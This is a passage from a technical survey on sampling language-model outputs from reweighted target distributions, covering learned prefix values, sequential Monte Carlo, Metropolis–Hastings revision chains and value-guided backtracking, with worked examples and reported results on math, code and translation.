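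Zhao and colleagues propose *contrastive twist learning*. At each length, reweighting the base model by the learned values gives an approximate distribution over prefixes. Training minimises the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to this approximation. Each update raises the learned values at prefixes drawn from the target and lowers them at prefixes drawn from the approximation. These effects balance when the distributions agree. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises giving too little probability to prefixes that are likely under the target, which makes the sampler less likely to discard promising prefixes.

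The method needs samples from the target, which the user lacked in the first place. Rejection sampling can supply them for training if good responses are not too rare. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues draw complete responses with the current values, weight them by the true weight function, and cut them to each length. In infilling, where the model writes text to fit a given continuation, one can get exact samples without extra computation by letting the base model write a longer passage and treating its ending as the given continuation.

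They compared four ways of learning values by measuring how far a single guided pass, q, ended up from the target. The tasks were toxic stories from a small story-writing model, one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium, and infilling of 15 tokens before a given 10. Each cell shows KL(q, target) and then KL(target, q), in nats:

| Learning method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
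| Contrastive | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| Averaging equation (soft Q-learning) | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.4, 15.0 |
| Target against base (SIXO) | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.3, 7.4 |
| Outcome prediction (FUDGE) | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |

Contrastive learning did best on the first two tasks and SIXO on infilling. Both language models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. The remaining errors are also substantial, since a divergence of 1.11 nats is compatible with a total variation distance of 0.6.

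Imperfect values can still greatly reduce computation. In a harder version of the story task, the target contained only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Zhao and colleagues used the learned values to draw stories, then reweighted them to correct the remaining error. They came close to exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer candidates than methods that drew tokens from the unguided base model.

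For reasoning tasks, scores often come from a *process reward model*, a learned model that rates unfinished solutions. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) treats such a model as an approximate prefix value and regards its imperfection as the main algorithmic difficulty. Whether the model estimates V depends on how it was trained. A model fitted to the outcomes of sampled completions does, but one trained to judge whether each step is correct does not, since a correct step may begin a proof that the base model cannot finish. V also depends on the base model, since the same half-written proof has a higher value for a model that is better at completing it.

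Some methods use an ordinary reward model to score the prefix with each candidate next token added, then multiply that token's probability by the exponential of the score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that this shortcut is a heuristic, because the target's next-token probability depends on all future tokens. When they tested it with a reward for helpfulness minus a penalty for harm, best-of-N outperformed the token-level methods. The result fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from inaccurate prefix values.

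The estimate takes less compute when the constraint is a grammar, because the parser already keeps a compact summary of the prefix. Özgü and colleagues use a lightweight model to predict a correction factor for each candidate token. Masking tools already expose the model's inputs: the token, the parser's state and the state of the lexer, which groups characters into symbols.

### How small errors compound

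A value that is nearly right at every prefix can still give a badly wrong distribution over long responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that writes H tokens, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a rule that forbids c. The target distribution is uniform over all length-H strings of a and b. The true value of a prefix without c is 2/3 raised to the number of tokens left. Suppose the learned value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise.

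The sampler then never writes c, but it chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, rather than 50%. Each token adds about 0.0011 nats to the KL divergence from the target, so the total grows in proportion to length:

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

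At length 10,000, the number of a's varies by only about 50 either way under each distribution, so the two distributions barely overlap. A validity check would not detect the problem, because every output obeys the rule. To keep the distance fixed as responses get longer, the relative error in the values must shrink in proportion to 1/√H.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives a general bound based on the one-step error, which is the gap between the learned value of a prefix and the average learned value one step later. If these two values always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, the total variation distance after T steps is at most 2Tε. The bound is therefore useful only when ε is below 1/(2T). The paper concludes that guidance with a larger ε is too weak to bring a meaningful improvement, but an upper bound can't establish that. In the example with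 a, b and c, the bound at length 100 is at least 10, while the actual distance is 0.19.

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the learned value has no bias towards any token but lags one step behind. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the weight is exp(number of 1s), so the target writes 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. The learned value of a prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last token. It is within a factor of 1.86 of the correct value at any length. But both candidates for the next token get the same score, so renormalising cancels it and the sampler writes 1 half the time, like the unguided base model. If the reward is the share of 1s and β is 1/H, the regularised objective J is 0.50 instead of the optimal 0.62.

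*Q-Steer* (2026), a method for generating molecules, uses the same fact to test whether learned values guide the choice of token. Its control experiment shuffles the values among the candidates, which keeps their overall spread but breaks the link between each token and its predicted outcome. Any gain that remains after shuffling must come from something other than that link.

Trained values can lag in this way when some prefixes are harder to judge than others. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which networks are known to struggle to learn. Later positions reveal the answer. A late value still shows whether the previous choice was good, which helps a sampler that can backtrack.

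Longer steps reduce both problems. If the sampler chooses ten tokens at a time in the example with a, b and c, it uses the learned value only at every tenth token, and only that token is biased. The distance at length 10,000 then falls from 0.98 to 0.55. The late value also guides every token in a step except the last. But per-step coverage rises from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so each step takes many more draws.

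### Values that are exact for another weight function

Errors in the values need not compound. In the identity, V(s) multiplies the probability of the step that completes s and divides the probability of the next step, so over a whole response these values cancel and leave only the final weight and Z. An overestimate of V(s) would therefore not change the response's probability if the next step's probability were divided by the same overestimate.

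A sampler with learned values instead renormalises, dividing by the average of the learned values one token later. In the example with a, b and c, the learned value after an a is 1.1 times the true one, but the average one token later is only 1.05 times the true one. The extra factor for each a never cancels, so the sampler behaves as if a response's weight were 1.1 raised to the number of a's. At length 100, it favours the string of all a's over the string of all b's by a factor of about 13,800.

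Suppose the learned value of every prefix equals the average of the learned values one token later, a property that Rohatgi and colleagues call consistency. Applying this equation repeatedly up to the end of the response shows that each learned value is the average, over the base model's completions, of the learned values of complete responses. Each learned value is therefore the exact prefix value for a slightly different weight function, and guided generation samples exactly from the base model reweighted by that function. The only error is the difference between that function and the true one. If the learned weight of every response is between exactly right and 10% too high, the odds of any event change by at most a factor of 1.1, so its probability changes by at most 2.4 percentage points, whatever the response length.

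Values defined by a second language model are automatically consistent. Let m(s) be the probability that this model begins a response with s, and define the value of s as m(s)/p(s). The averaging equation holds because the second model's next-token probabilities add up to one. Rohatgi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such implied values seemed to guide the choice of individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones, and suggest consistency as an explanation.

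Guiding the base model with these values is equivalent to sampling from the second model, so the difficulty shifts to training that model. If it writes *a* 52.4% of the time where the target does so 50% of the time, its outputs are exactly as wrong as in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*. Its implied values are consistent, but for long responses they are not within 10% of the true ones. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implied values may be harder to learn.

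Zhao and colleagues compared learned values with second models trained directly towards each target, and the better approach varied by task. On infilling, where exact target samples were available for training, the best second model had a KL(q, target) of 13.3 nats, against 20.3 for the best learned values. On one-star reviews, where training relied on approximate samples, the best second model had 0.72 nats and the contrastive values had 0.55.

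## Sequential Monte Carlo: copying and dropping partial responses

A sampler that uses estimated values to write a single response cannot undo a bad choice caused by errors in those values. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) writes several responses in parallel. After each step, it copies the partial responses that look promising and drops others. As the number of partial responses grows, the distribution of its output approaches the target distribution, even if the estimated values are wrong. Engineers have used SMC since the 1990s, often under the name particle filtering, for tasks such as locating a robot from noisy sensor readings.

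### The algorithm

Let V̂(s) be the estimated value of a prefix s. For a complete response, V̂ equals the true weight w. SMC starts with N empty prefixes, called *particles*, and repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one step drawn from the base model. A step can be a token, a sentence or a longer block.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. They become the new set.

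After the last step, the sampler returns one particle, again chosen with probability proportional to weight.

In the four-response example with exact values, four particles might open with A, A, A and B. The empty prefix has value 0.18, so each A has weight 0.1/0.18 = 0.56 and B has weight 0.9/0.18 = 5. Each resampling draw picks B with probability 75% and each A with probability 8.3%, so a typical result is three copies of B and one A. If the three B particles then draw x as their second token and the A particle draws y, the weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11 for each Bx and 0 for Ay, so the sampler returns Bx.

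This round was lucky because at least one particle opened with a token other than A. All four particles open with A 66% of the time, and resampling cannot introduce a token that no particle contains. Over all possible runs, SMC with four particles returns a valid response 57% of the time, barely more than best-of-4 at 55%.

The advantage appears in longer responses. For the prompt with ten independent items, each step can be one whole item. A particle writes a valid item with probability 0.18. With 32 particles, the chance that all of them fail on a given item is 0.82³², or 0.17%, and the chance that this happens on any of the ten items is 1.7%. If it doesn't happen, the sampler returns an exact sample from the target after writing 320 items. Rejection sampling on whole responses needs about 28 million lists of ten items.

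### Why errors in the values cancel

If the values are exact, the guided single pass of the previous section is cheaper still. The case for SMC rests on what happens when they are not. Over a whole response, the weights multiply to

V̂(y₁)/V̂(empty) · V̂(y₁y₂)/V̂(y₁) · … · w(y)/V̂(y₁…y_T₋₁) = w(y)/V̂(empty)

The intermediate values cancel, as they do not in a guided single pass, and only the true weight and a constant remain.

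The cancellation leads to an exact identity. For one run of SMC, let Ẑ be V̂(empty) times the average weight at each step, all multiplied together. In the four-particle run above, Ẑ is 0.18 × 1.67 × 0.83 = 0.25, while the true Z is 0.18. Let ν(y) be the probability that the final draw returns y, given the particles in that run. Then

average over runs of Ẑ · ν(y) = p(y) · w(y)

This holds for any number of particles and any positive V̂. Adding up over all responses shows that Ẑ equals Z on average. The sampler's output probability for y is the average of ν(y), while its target probability is the average of (Ẑ/Z) · ν(y). The two differ only to the extent that Ẑ varies from run to run, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* turns this into a bound:

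total variation distance ≤ ½ · (average of |Ẑ/Z − 1|)

If Ẑ misses Z by 10% on average, the total variation distance is at most 0.05.

The lagging value from the previous section could not steer a guided pass towards writing 1, but it can steer SMC. A particle that has just written 1 gets no extra weight in that round. In the next round its weight is e times that of a particle that wrote 0, so resampling favours it. The information arrives a step late, but before the sampler has committed to one response.

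### Better proposals

The particles need not come from the base model. If the sampler draws the next token v from another distribution q(v | s), called the *proposal*, it multiplies the weight by p(v | s)/q(v | s) to compensate. Zhao and colleagues show that the best proposal for a single step is the guided distribution, proportional to p(v | s) · V̂(sv). It minimises the variance of that step's weight, which becomes

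(the sum of p(v | s) · V̂(sv) over all tokens v) / V̂(s)

The weight no longer depends on which token the particle drew. It compares the estimate at s with the average estimate one token later. If the estimates are exact, the weight is always 1 and resampling is unnecessary.

In the example with tokens a, b and c, where the learned value was 10% too high after an a, on average 52.4% of guided particles end in a. At the next step, a particle ending in a has weight 1.05/1.1 = 0.955 and a particle ending in b has weight 1.05. The first weight is 1/1.1 times the second, which cancels the 10% error.

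A good proposal can make resampling largely unnecessary. On the stories rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, Zhao and colleagues found that SMC with the unguided base model as its proposal eventually came close to exact samples, but needed many particles. With the guided proposal, resampling made no visible difference.

### Effective sample size and shared ancestors

Resampling adds random noise of its own, so many implementations skip it while the weights are still similar. They measure similarity with the *effective sample size*:

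ESS = 1 / (the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to one)

The effective sample size (ESS) ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when the weights are equal. For the opening A, A, A, B, it is 1/(3 × 0.083² + 0.75²) = 1.7. The sampler resamples when the ESS falls below a threshold, often half of N, and otherwise multiplies the old weights by the new ones. Zhao and colleagues got similar results from this rule and from resampling at every step.

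The ESS can be high even when the particles represent the target poorly. If all four particles open with A, their weights are equal and the ESS is 4, but the particles miss half of the target.

Repeated resampling also reduces variety. Even with equal weights, each of 32 particles has a 36% chance of being dropped in a given round. Any two particles have a 1 in 32 chance of being copies of the same particle from the previous round, and the most recent common ancestor of all 32 is about 60 rounds back on average. After 100 rounds, the particles therefore typically share their first 40 or so tokens. Unequal weights make this worse. The returned response may still be a good sample on its own, but a user who wants several different responses, or the best of the final set, may find that all 32 begin the same way.

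*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes making the resampling probabilities more equal when the ESS is low. At step t of T, the method divides each particle's score by a temperature of (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T) before exponentiating, so the temperature is higher when the ESS is low, especially early on. According to the text, the scaling settles at 1 by the end, but the printed formula sends the temperature to zero, which would select only the highest score. Making the probabilities more equal preserves more prefixes, but it also changes the distribution that the sampler approaches unless each particle carries forward the part of its weight that resampling did not use.

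### Bounding the normalising constant from both sides

In most applications the target probabilities are unknown, so a sampler's error is hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues address this with two estimates of log Z, one too low on average and the other too high.

The low estimate is log Ẑ from an ordinary run. Ẑ is right on average, and the logarithm of a varying quantity is on average below the logarithm of its mean. The high estimate needs one exact sample from the target. SMC runs with that sample as one of its particles and keeps at least one copy of it through every resampling, while the other particles behave as usual. Any given set of particles and copying choices is Ẑ/Z times as likely in this modified run as in an ordinary one. The average of log(Ẑ/Z) over modified runs is therefore a KL divergence, which cannot be negative:

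average log Ẑ, ordinary runs ≤ log Z ≤ average log Ẑ, runs with an exact sample

The gap between the two ends is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between ordinary and modified runs. Comparing only the returned responses discards information, which cannot increase a divergence, so the gap is an upper bound on KL(sampler, target) + KL(target, sampler).

In the four-response example at β = 0.25, log Z is 2.37. With one draw from the base model, the two estimates average 0.72 and 3.69. With four complete draws and no resampling along the way, they average 1.57 and 2.86. The gap between the two averages, which is an upper bound on the error, therefore falls from 2.97 to 1.29 nats.

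Measuring KL divergence in both directions helps detect samplers that miss part of the target. On the toxic-story task with a graded weight, a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the lowest KL(q, target), at 0.98 nats, compared with 1.11 for a guided pass with contrastive values. For KL(target, q), the PPO model had 1.32 nats and the guided pass had 1.07. The PPO model stayed closer to stories that are likely under the target but gave too little probability to some of them.

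The method needs an exact sample, so it is mainly limited to test problems. Zhao and colleagues obtained exact samples for the rarest toxic stories by rejection sampling, which took a lot of computation. A wide gap between the bounds is also hard to interpret, because the bounds can be loose even if the returned response is nearly right.

### How many particles are enough

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* proves a guarantee for SMC with base-model proposals in terms of two quantities. One is the per-step coverage C. The other, D, measures the error of the values. At each length, draw prefixes from the target, multiply the average of V̂/V by the average of V/V̂, and subtract one. D is the largest result over all lengths, and it is zero when the estimates are proportional to the true values. For responses of H steps,

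total variation distance ≤ √(H² · C · (D + 1)/N)

Errors in the values at different lengths do not multiply together. D is 0.21 for the lagging value, regardless of response length, and 0.002 for the example with a, b and c. A guided pass gave badly wrong results in both cases.

The error guarantee requires far more particles than experimenters typically use. With H = 100, C = 2 and exact values, bounding the error by 0.1 takes two million particles. With the typical 32, the bound is 25, which is too large to guarantee anything.

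Two million particles are enough, but nobody has shown that so many are necessary. The proof adds up the fluctuations in Ẑ from all H steps as if they never cancelled, so its bound can be far too high. For the ten-item prompt, the formula gives about 56,000 particles for an error of 0.1, whereas a direct calculation gives 23. The paper also proves that SMC can need a number of particles proportional to √H, even with exact values and C = 2. For H = 100 that is on the order of ten, which leaves a very wide gap between the proven lower and upper bounds.

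*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives a different count. It assumes that the estimated value never changes by more than a factor L in one step, up or down, and that each estimate agrees with the average estimate one step later within a factor of 1 + ε. To reach a total variation distance of δ over T steps, it is enough to have

N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

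With L = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 32,000 particles for ε = 0, about 12 million for ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ for ε = 0.1. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded and the number of particles grows polynomially with length. The paper also proves that, on some problems, the running time of any sampler that can only draw steps from the base model and query V̂ must grow at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3).

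These results seem to conflict with the guarantee based on D. For the lagging value at length 100, that guarantee requires 1.8 million particles, while the formula with ε, which is 0.86 here, gives more than 10¹⁶⁰. The difference is whether one-step errors accumulate. In the hard problems, they push in the same direction step after step, until V̂ is exponentially far from V. The lagging value also has large one-step errors, but it stays within a factor of 1.86 of V. A small ε at every step is therefore sufficient for SMC to work but not necessary, and testing V̂ only for agreement between neighbouring steps can make a usable value estimate look unusable.

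### Rejection within SMC, and the limits of not looking ahead

SMC needs more particles as responses get longer even when the values are exact, although a guided pass then needs only one. This is because each particle's chance of survival depends on the total weight of the set, which varies with the tokens sampled for the other particles.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* proposes a variant that removes this dependence. It picks a current particle uniformly at random, extends it with the base model, and accepts the result with probability V̂(new)/(η · V̂(old)), where η is at least the largest possible value of V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has accepted N particles, which form the new set. With exact values, even a single particle gives an exact sample. In general, the total variation distance is at most H · √(D/N), which goes to zero as the values improve. In the example with a, b and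 c at length 100, this bound guarantees an error of 0.1 with about 2,300 particles, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary SMC. The user has to know an η that is large enough, and each acceptance takes up to about η draws on average when the values are nearly consistent.

Another modification uses Ẑ to decide whether to keep a whole run. The average of Ẑ · ν(y) is exactly p(y) · w(y), so accepting each run with probability proportional to Ẑ, and starting again after a rejection, would give exact samples. This fails only when Ẑ is so large that the acceptance probability would exceed 1. If V̂ is within a constant factor of V at every prefix, using a number of particles roughly proportional to H makes such large values rare, and the remaining error falls exponentially as the number of particles grows.

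SMC and its rejection variant both choose which partial responses to keep without using later values. The paper calls such methods *myopic* and proves that a fixed number of particles is not enough for them as responses grow longer, even with C = 2 and values within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the truth. With at most log H/(4 log log H) particles, where H is the number of steps in the response, any myopic method can almost entirely miss an event that has probability 1/2 or more under the target. This bound is only 1.3 particles for a response of a million steps, so it doesn't help in choosing how many to use in practice.

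### Testing the theory on a language model

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* tests these predictions on a prompt-switching task because the true values are known. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B answering one prompt, and the target is the same model answering another, such as the same story request in a different style. The true value of a prefix is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt, which is easy to compute.

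One experiment kept the base and target prompts fixed and distorted the values towards 50 other writing styles. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, SMC's sampling error was larger when the distorted values were further from the true ones. Another experiment used exact values with 32 tokens and varied the target prompt. The error was larger when the target was further from the base model at each token, as expected from the role of C.

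The experiments provide only qualitative support. C and D were too large to estimate reliably, so the experiments used KL divergences instead. The paper acknowledges that the values of D in these tests are much larger than the numbers of particles, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The measure of sampling error compared only the average log-probabilities of the outputs under the two prompts, and these averages could match even for two quite different sets of stories.

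### Results on mathematics and code

For reasoning tasks, *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf process reward model and requires no training. It treats the reward model's score for each step as the probability that a judge accepts the step, and targets the posterior over solutions given that the judge accepts every step. Each solution is therefore weighted by the product of its step scores. The exact value of a prefix would be the product of the scores so far times the average product of the scores still to come, but the paper's particle filter omits the second factor.

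The method departs from the posterior in other ways. As printed in the paper, the resampling probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the weight, not the weight itself. For weights between 0 and 1, this makes the best particle at most 2.7 times as likely to survive as the worst, which protects solutions with poor early scores, as intended. At the end, a reward model picks the highest-scoring solution, so the output is the best of a set rather than a sample from the posterior.

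They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. Each method that used a reward model had 32 generations per problem and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. Each cell shows the share of MATH500 and the number of AIME problems solved:

| Model | Greedy, one response | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
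| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.4%, 1 | 67.8%, 1 | 76.2%, 5 | 79.3%, 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0%, 3 | 81.8%, 4 | 83.0%, 4 | 84.6%, 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6%, 5 | 82.6%, 5 | 86.9%, 7 | 87.7%, 10 |

The gain over best-of-N is clear, especially for the weakest model, but the gain over beam search is less certain. For the largest model, the gain over beam search is four problems in MATH500 and three in AIME. Puri and colleagues report that the filter needs 4 to 16 times fewer generations than a parallel form of beam search to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes the reward model's computation. In two of the three rows, the reward model is several times larger than the model writing the solutions, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running it can add considerable delay.

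*Reject, Resample, Repeat* checked whether SMC does worse on some problems despite the average gain. It ran SMC with 32 particles and best-of-N with 32 samples, each 100 times on every MATH500 problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds back an estimate of the future part. Its decoder extends 16 particles in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and 64 for code, and resamples when the ESS is low. If resampling produces duplicates with a low reward, the decoder proposes a new last block for each. It writes two short continuations from the old version and two from the new, then switches to the new version with a chance that depends on their probabilities and rewards. This also restores some of the variety that resampling removed.

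With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method solved 79.0% of MATH500, compared with 71.0% for SMC with the same reward but no look ahead. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, the full method solved 87.8% and the simpler version 78.7%. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of rewriting duplicates, since the simpler version does neither. The full method also uses extra tokens on continuations, but in a test on 82 of the HumanEval tasks, giving the simpler version more tokens stopped helping at about 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per task.

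The HumanEval scores are weaker evidence of an advantage over best-of-N, which scored 60.9% in the evaluation by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. Their reward comes from running unit tests on the code, and unit tests also determine whether an answer counts as correct. On the 82 tasks tested, best-of-N ranked its candidates by the base model's probability, without access to test results. A fair comparison would let best-of-N run the same tests and return any program that passes. The decoder also uses one target to weight particles and another to decide whether to replace a block, so its output is not guaranteed to follow either.

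In the mathematical experiments of *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, accuracy even improved as sampling moved further from the target. The paper made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme on ten MATH500 problems. More extreme scores often increased the estimated D, which should make sampling worse, yet the particles SMC returned were more often correct. The suggested explanation is that extreme scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions and also some of the right ones. Losing a few correct solutions increases the distance from the target but does not reduce accuracy if others remain. In the four-response example, a sampler that always returns Ax has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the hard-rule target and is valid every time. These results show that D is the wrong measure of quality when any correct answer will do, but ten problems and one way of changing the scores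 are not enough to show that better value estimates are useless for mathematics.

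## Markov chains that revise a response

Sequential Monte Carlo can drop a partial response that is going badly, but it cannot change a token in one it keeps. Another family of samplers repeatedly revises a single text. Each revision depends only on the current text, so the sequence of texts is a *Markov chain*. The revision rule is chosen so that, in the long run, the chain visits each response in proportion to its probability under the target distribution.

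### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The most common recipe for such a chain dates from physics simulations of 1953. From the current response y, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm draws a candidate y′ from a proposal distribution q(y′ | y) and accepts it with probability

min(1, target(y′) · q(y | y′) / (target(y) · q(y′ | y)))

If the chain rejects the candidate, it keeps y and counts it again. The normalizing constant Z cancels in the acceptance ratio, so the rule needs only p(y) · w(y) for the current response and the candidate.

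To see why the rule works, suppose the chain is at each response y with its target probability. The probability that it is at y and then moves to y′ is target(y) · q(y′ | y) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of target(y) · q(y′ | y) and target(y′) · q(y | y′). Swapping y and y′ gives the same number, so equal amounts of probability flow in each direction between any two responses. This property, called *detailed balance*, means that a further step leaves the target distribution unchanged. If the chain can also reach every response and does not fall into a fixed cycle, it converges to the target from any starting point.

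### Cutting a response and regenerating the rest

For text, the usual proposal picks a random position in the response, deletes everything from there on, and lets the base model write a new ending. The old and new responses share the text before the cut. The base probability of the new ending appears once in the target and once in the proposal, and the same is true of the old ending, so all the base probabilities cancel. The acceptance probability becomes

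min(1, w(y′)/w(y) · (length of y)/(length of y′))

The length factor is needed because a longer response has more places to cut, which makes the reverse move from any particular place less likely. The user needs only a model that can continue a given text and a weight for complete responses, not token probabilities or prefix values. The same move also works with proposals restricted to grammatical text and with targets built from the base model's own likelihood.

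In the four-response example under the hard rule, a chain that starts at Ax keeps A half the time and resamples only the second token, getting either x again or an invalid y, which is rejected. The other half of the time it resamples both tokens and gets Bx with probability 0.09. So it moves from Ax to Bx with probability 4.5% per step, and from Bx to Ax with the same probability. In the long run the chain splits its time 50/50 between the two, as it should, but it stays on one response for 22 steps on average. It takes 42 steps for the probability of Ax to come within one percentage point of a half. Rejection sampling produces an exact sample after 5.6 draws on average.

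A chain *mixes* as its state becomes independent of its starting point. If it mixes slowly, its output still depends on where it began even after many steps, and successive samples are nearly identical. For responses of equal length n, a step cuts at the very start with probability 1/n. Such a step is at least as likely to end at any given response as a single attempt of rejection sampling, which succeeds with probability 1/C, where C is the whole-response coverage. The total variation distance after t steps is therefore at most (1 − 1/(nC))ᵗ. This guarantee is about n times worse than the one for rejection sampling, so the argument for using the chain depends on it doing better in practice than in the worst case.

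The chain can do better when rewards are graded, because it can keep a good beginning and try several endings. But it can also get stuck on a good beginning. For example, if a list has ten valid items and the chain is equally likely to cut at each of the ten item boundaries, it replaces the last item alone with another valid draw in 1.8% of steps. To replace the first item, it must regenerate all ten and get ten valid ones, which happens about once in 280 million steps.

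### QUEST: sampling translations by estimated quality

In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this chain for machine translation. Their reward is the score from COMETKIWI-XL, a model that estimates translation quality without a human reference. They wanted a varied set of good translations because picking only the highest-scoring one raises the risk of errors that the score doesn't reflect.

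Faria and colleagues' main target leaves out the base model and makes each translation's probability proportional to exp(r/β). The endings' base probabilities then no longer cancel in the acceptance rule, which favours endings that the base model rarely writes. Exact samples from this target could be mostly meaningless strings, because these vastly outnumber translations and, unless β is very small, can have more total probability than all the good translations. A short chain never reaches those strings, because the base model writes every candidate. When Faria and colleagues compared this target with the usual one, which includes the base model, translation quality was similar and this target gave slightly more varied translations.

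They ran chains of 128 steps with two 7-billion-parameter translation models, between English and German and between English and Russian, and compared them with 128 ordinary samples. The chains gave a better combination of quality and variety in six of eight settings when quality was measured with a different metric, XCOMET-XL, with gains of up to 2 points for English and Russian. Ordinary sampling did better from German to English, where some of the source texts are longer passages. The chains did better in all eight settings on COMETKIWI-XL, the reward, so part of the gain on the reward did not carry over to XCOMET-XL.

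The ordinary samples are a weak baseline because they made no use of the reward. A smaller test on summaries used a stronger baseline, which resampled ordinary outputs in proportion to their weights. The reward in that test depended only on length, so the correct distribution was known, and the chain came closer to it than resampling did.

The chain generates about half as many tokens as ordinary sampling, since a random cut keeps half the text on average. It still took 6 hours for 2,000 source texts on one graphics processor, compared with 1 hour for ordinary sampling, because the steps must run one after another and each needs a call to the scoring model. Changing one word at a time would require less computation per step, but in a test on one sentence with 25,000 candidates per method, single-word changes almost always lowered the reward, while about half of the regenerated endings raised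 it.

Faria and colleagues also observed slow mixing like that in the ten-item list. With a small β, accepted changes clustered near the end of the sentence, and many reproduced text the chain had already visited. They suggest running several chains in parallel to get more varied openings.

### A walk that adds and deletes tokens

If estimated prefix values are available, a chain can work on unfinished responses and revise them one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues call their version VGB, for value-guided sampling with backtracking. It starts from the empty prefix. At a prefix s, it chooses between these moves with probability proportional to their weights:

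- add the token v, with weight p(v | s) · V̂(sv)
- delete the last token, with weight V̂(s)

From the empty prefix the walk can only add a token, and from a complete response it can only delete the last one. It weights additions the same way a guided single pass does, so the option to delete is the only change. In the theoretical version, the walk also stays put with probability 1/2 at each step, because otherwise it would alternate between prefixes of even and odd length. After a fixed number of steps, it returns its current text if that is a complete response, and otherwise starts again.

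The prefixes form a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and the complete responses at the leaves. If the branch between s and sv has weight p(sv) · V̂(sv), where p(sv) is the base probability of a response starting with sv, then the branches below s have weights p(s) · p(v | s) · V̂(sv) and the branch above it has weight p(s) · V̂(s). Dividing these by p(s) gives the weights in the list, so VGB picks each branch in proportion to its weight. Any such walk satisfies detailed balance when each prefix is assigned the total weight of its branches, so in the long run VGB visits each prefix in proportion to that total.

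A complete response y has only one branch, whose weight is p(y) · w(y). The walk therefore visits complete responses in the target proportions even if the prefix values are wrong, as long as they are positive. Wrong values do change how long the walk spends on unfinished text and how fast it mixes.

If the estimated value in the four-response example is 1 for both A and B, instead of the true 0.1 and 0.9, a guided pass starts with A 90% of the time. In VGB, the branches to A and B then have weights 0.9 and 0.1, but the branches to Ax and Bx both have weight 0.09. The walk spends 7.6% of its time on complete responses, split evenly between Ax and Bx.

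This holds only if the walk runs long enough and the user reads its state at a fixed time. To save computation, Rohatgi and colleagues instead stop the walk at the first complete response in their experiments, which they acknowledge can bias the output. From A, the walk moves on to Ax with probability 0.1/1.1, or 9%, and otherwise returns to the start. From B, it moves on to Bx with probability 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Including the choice of first token, each attempt ends at Ax with probability 0.082 and at Bx with probability 0.047. The first complete response is therefore Ax 63% of the time and Bx 37%. This is much closer to the target than the guided pass, but it is not exact, and running longer cannot improve it because the walk has already stopped.

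Stopping early does no harm if the values are exact. The weights for adding tokens then sum to V(s), which is also the weight for deleting, so the walk is equally likely to add or delete at every unfinished prefix except the empty one. The choice between adding and deleting therefore does not depend on the text, and the walk draws each added token from the target's next-token distribution.

The method is slow because a walk that goes forward and backward equally often takes H² moves on average to first reach length H from length 0. For 100 tokens, that is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for an equally accurate guided pass.

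The extra moves help when the values are wrong. With the value that lags one token behind, a guided pass writes 0 and 1 equally often, although 1 is more likely under the target. VGB also adds them equally often at first, but then deletes a new 0 with probability 65% and a new 1 with probability 41%.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem assumes that the weights of complete responses are exact and that every estimated prefix value is within a factor 1 + ε of the true one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk comes within total variation distance δ of the target, given that it ends on a complete response, after a number of steps proportional to

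H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

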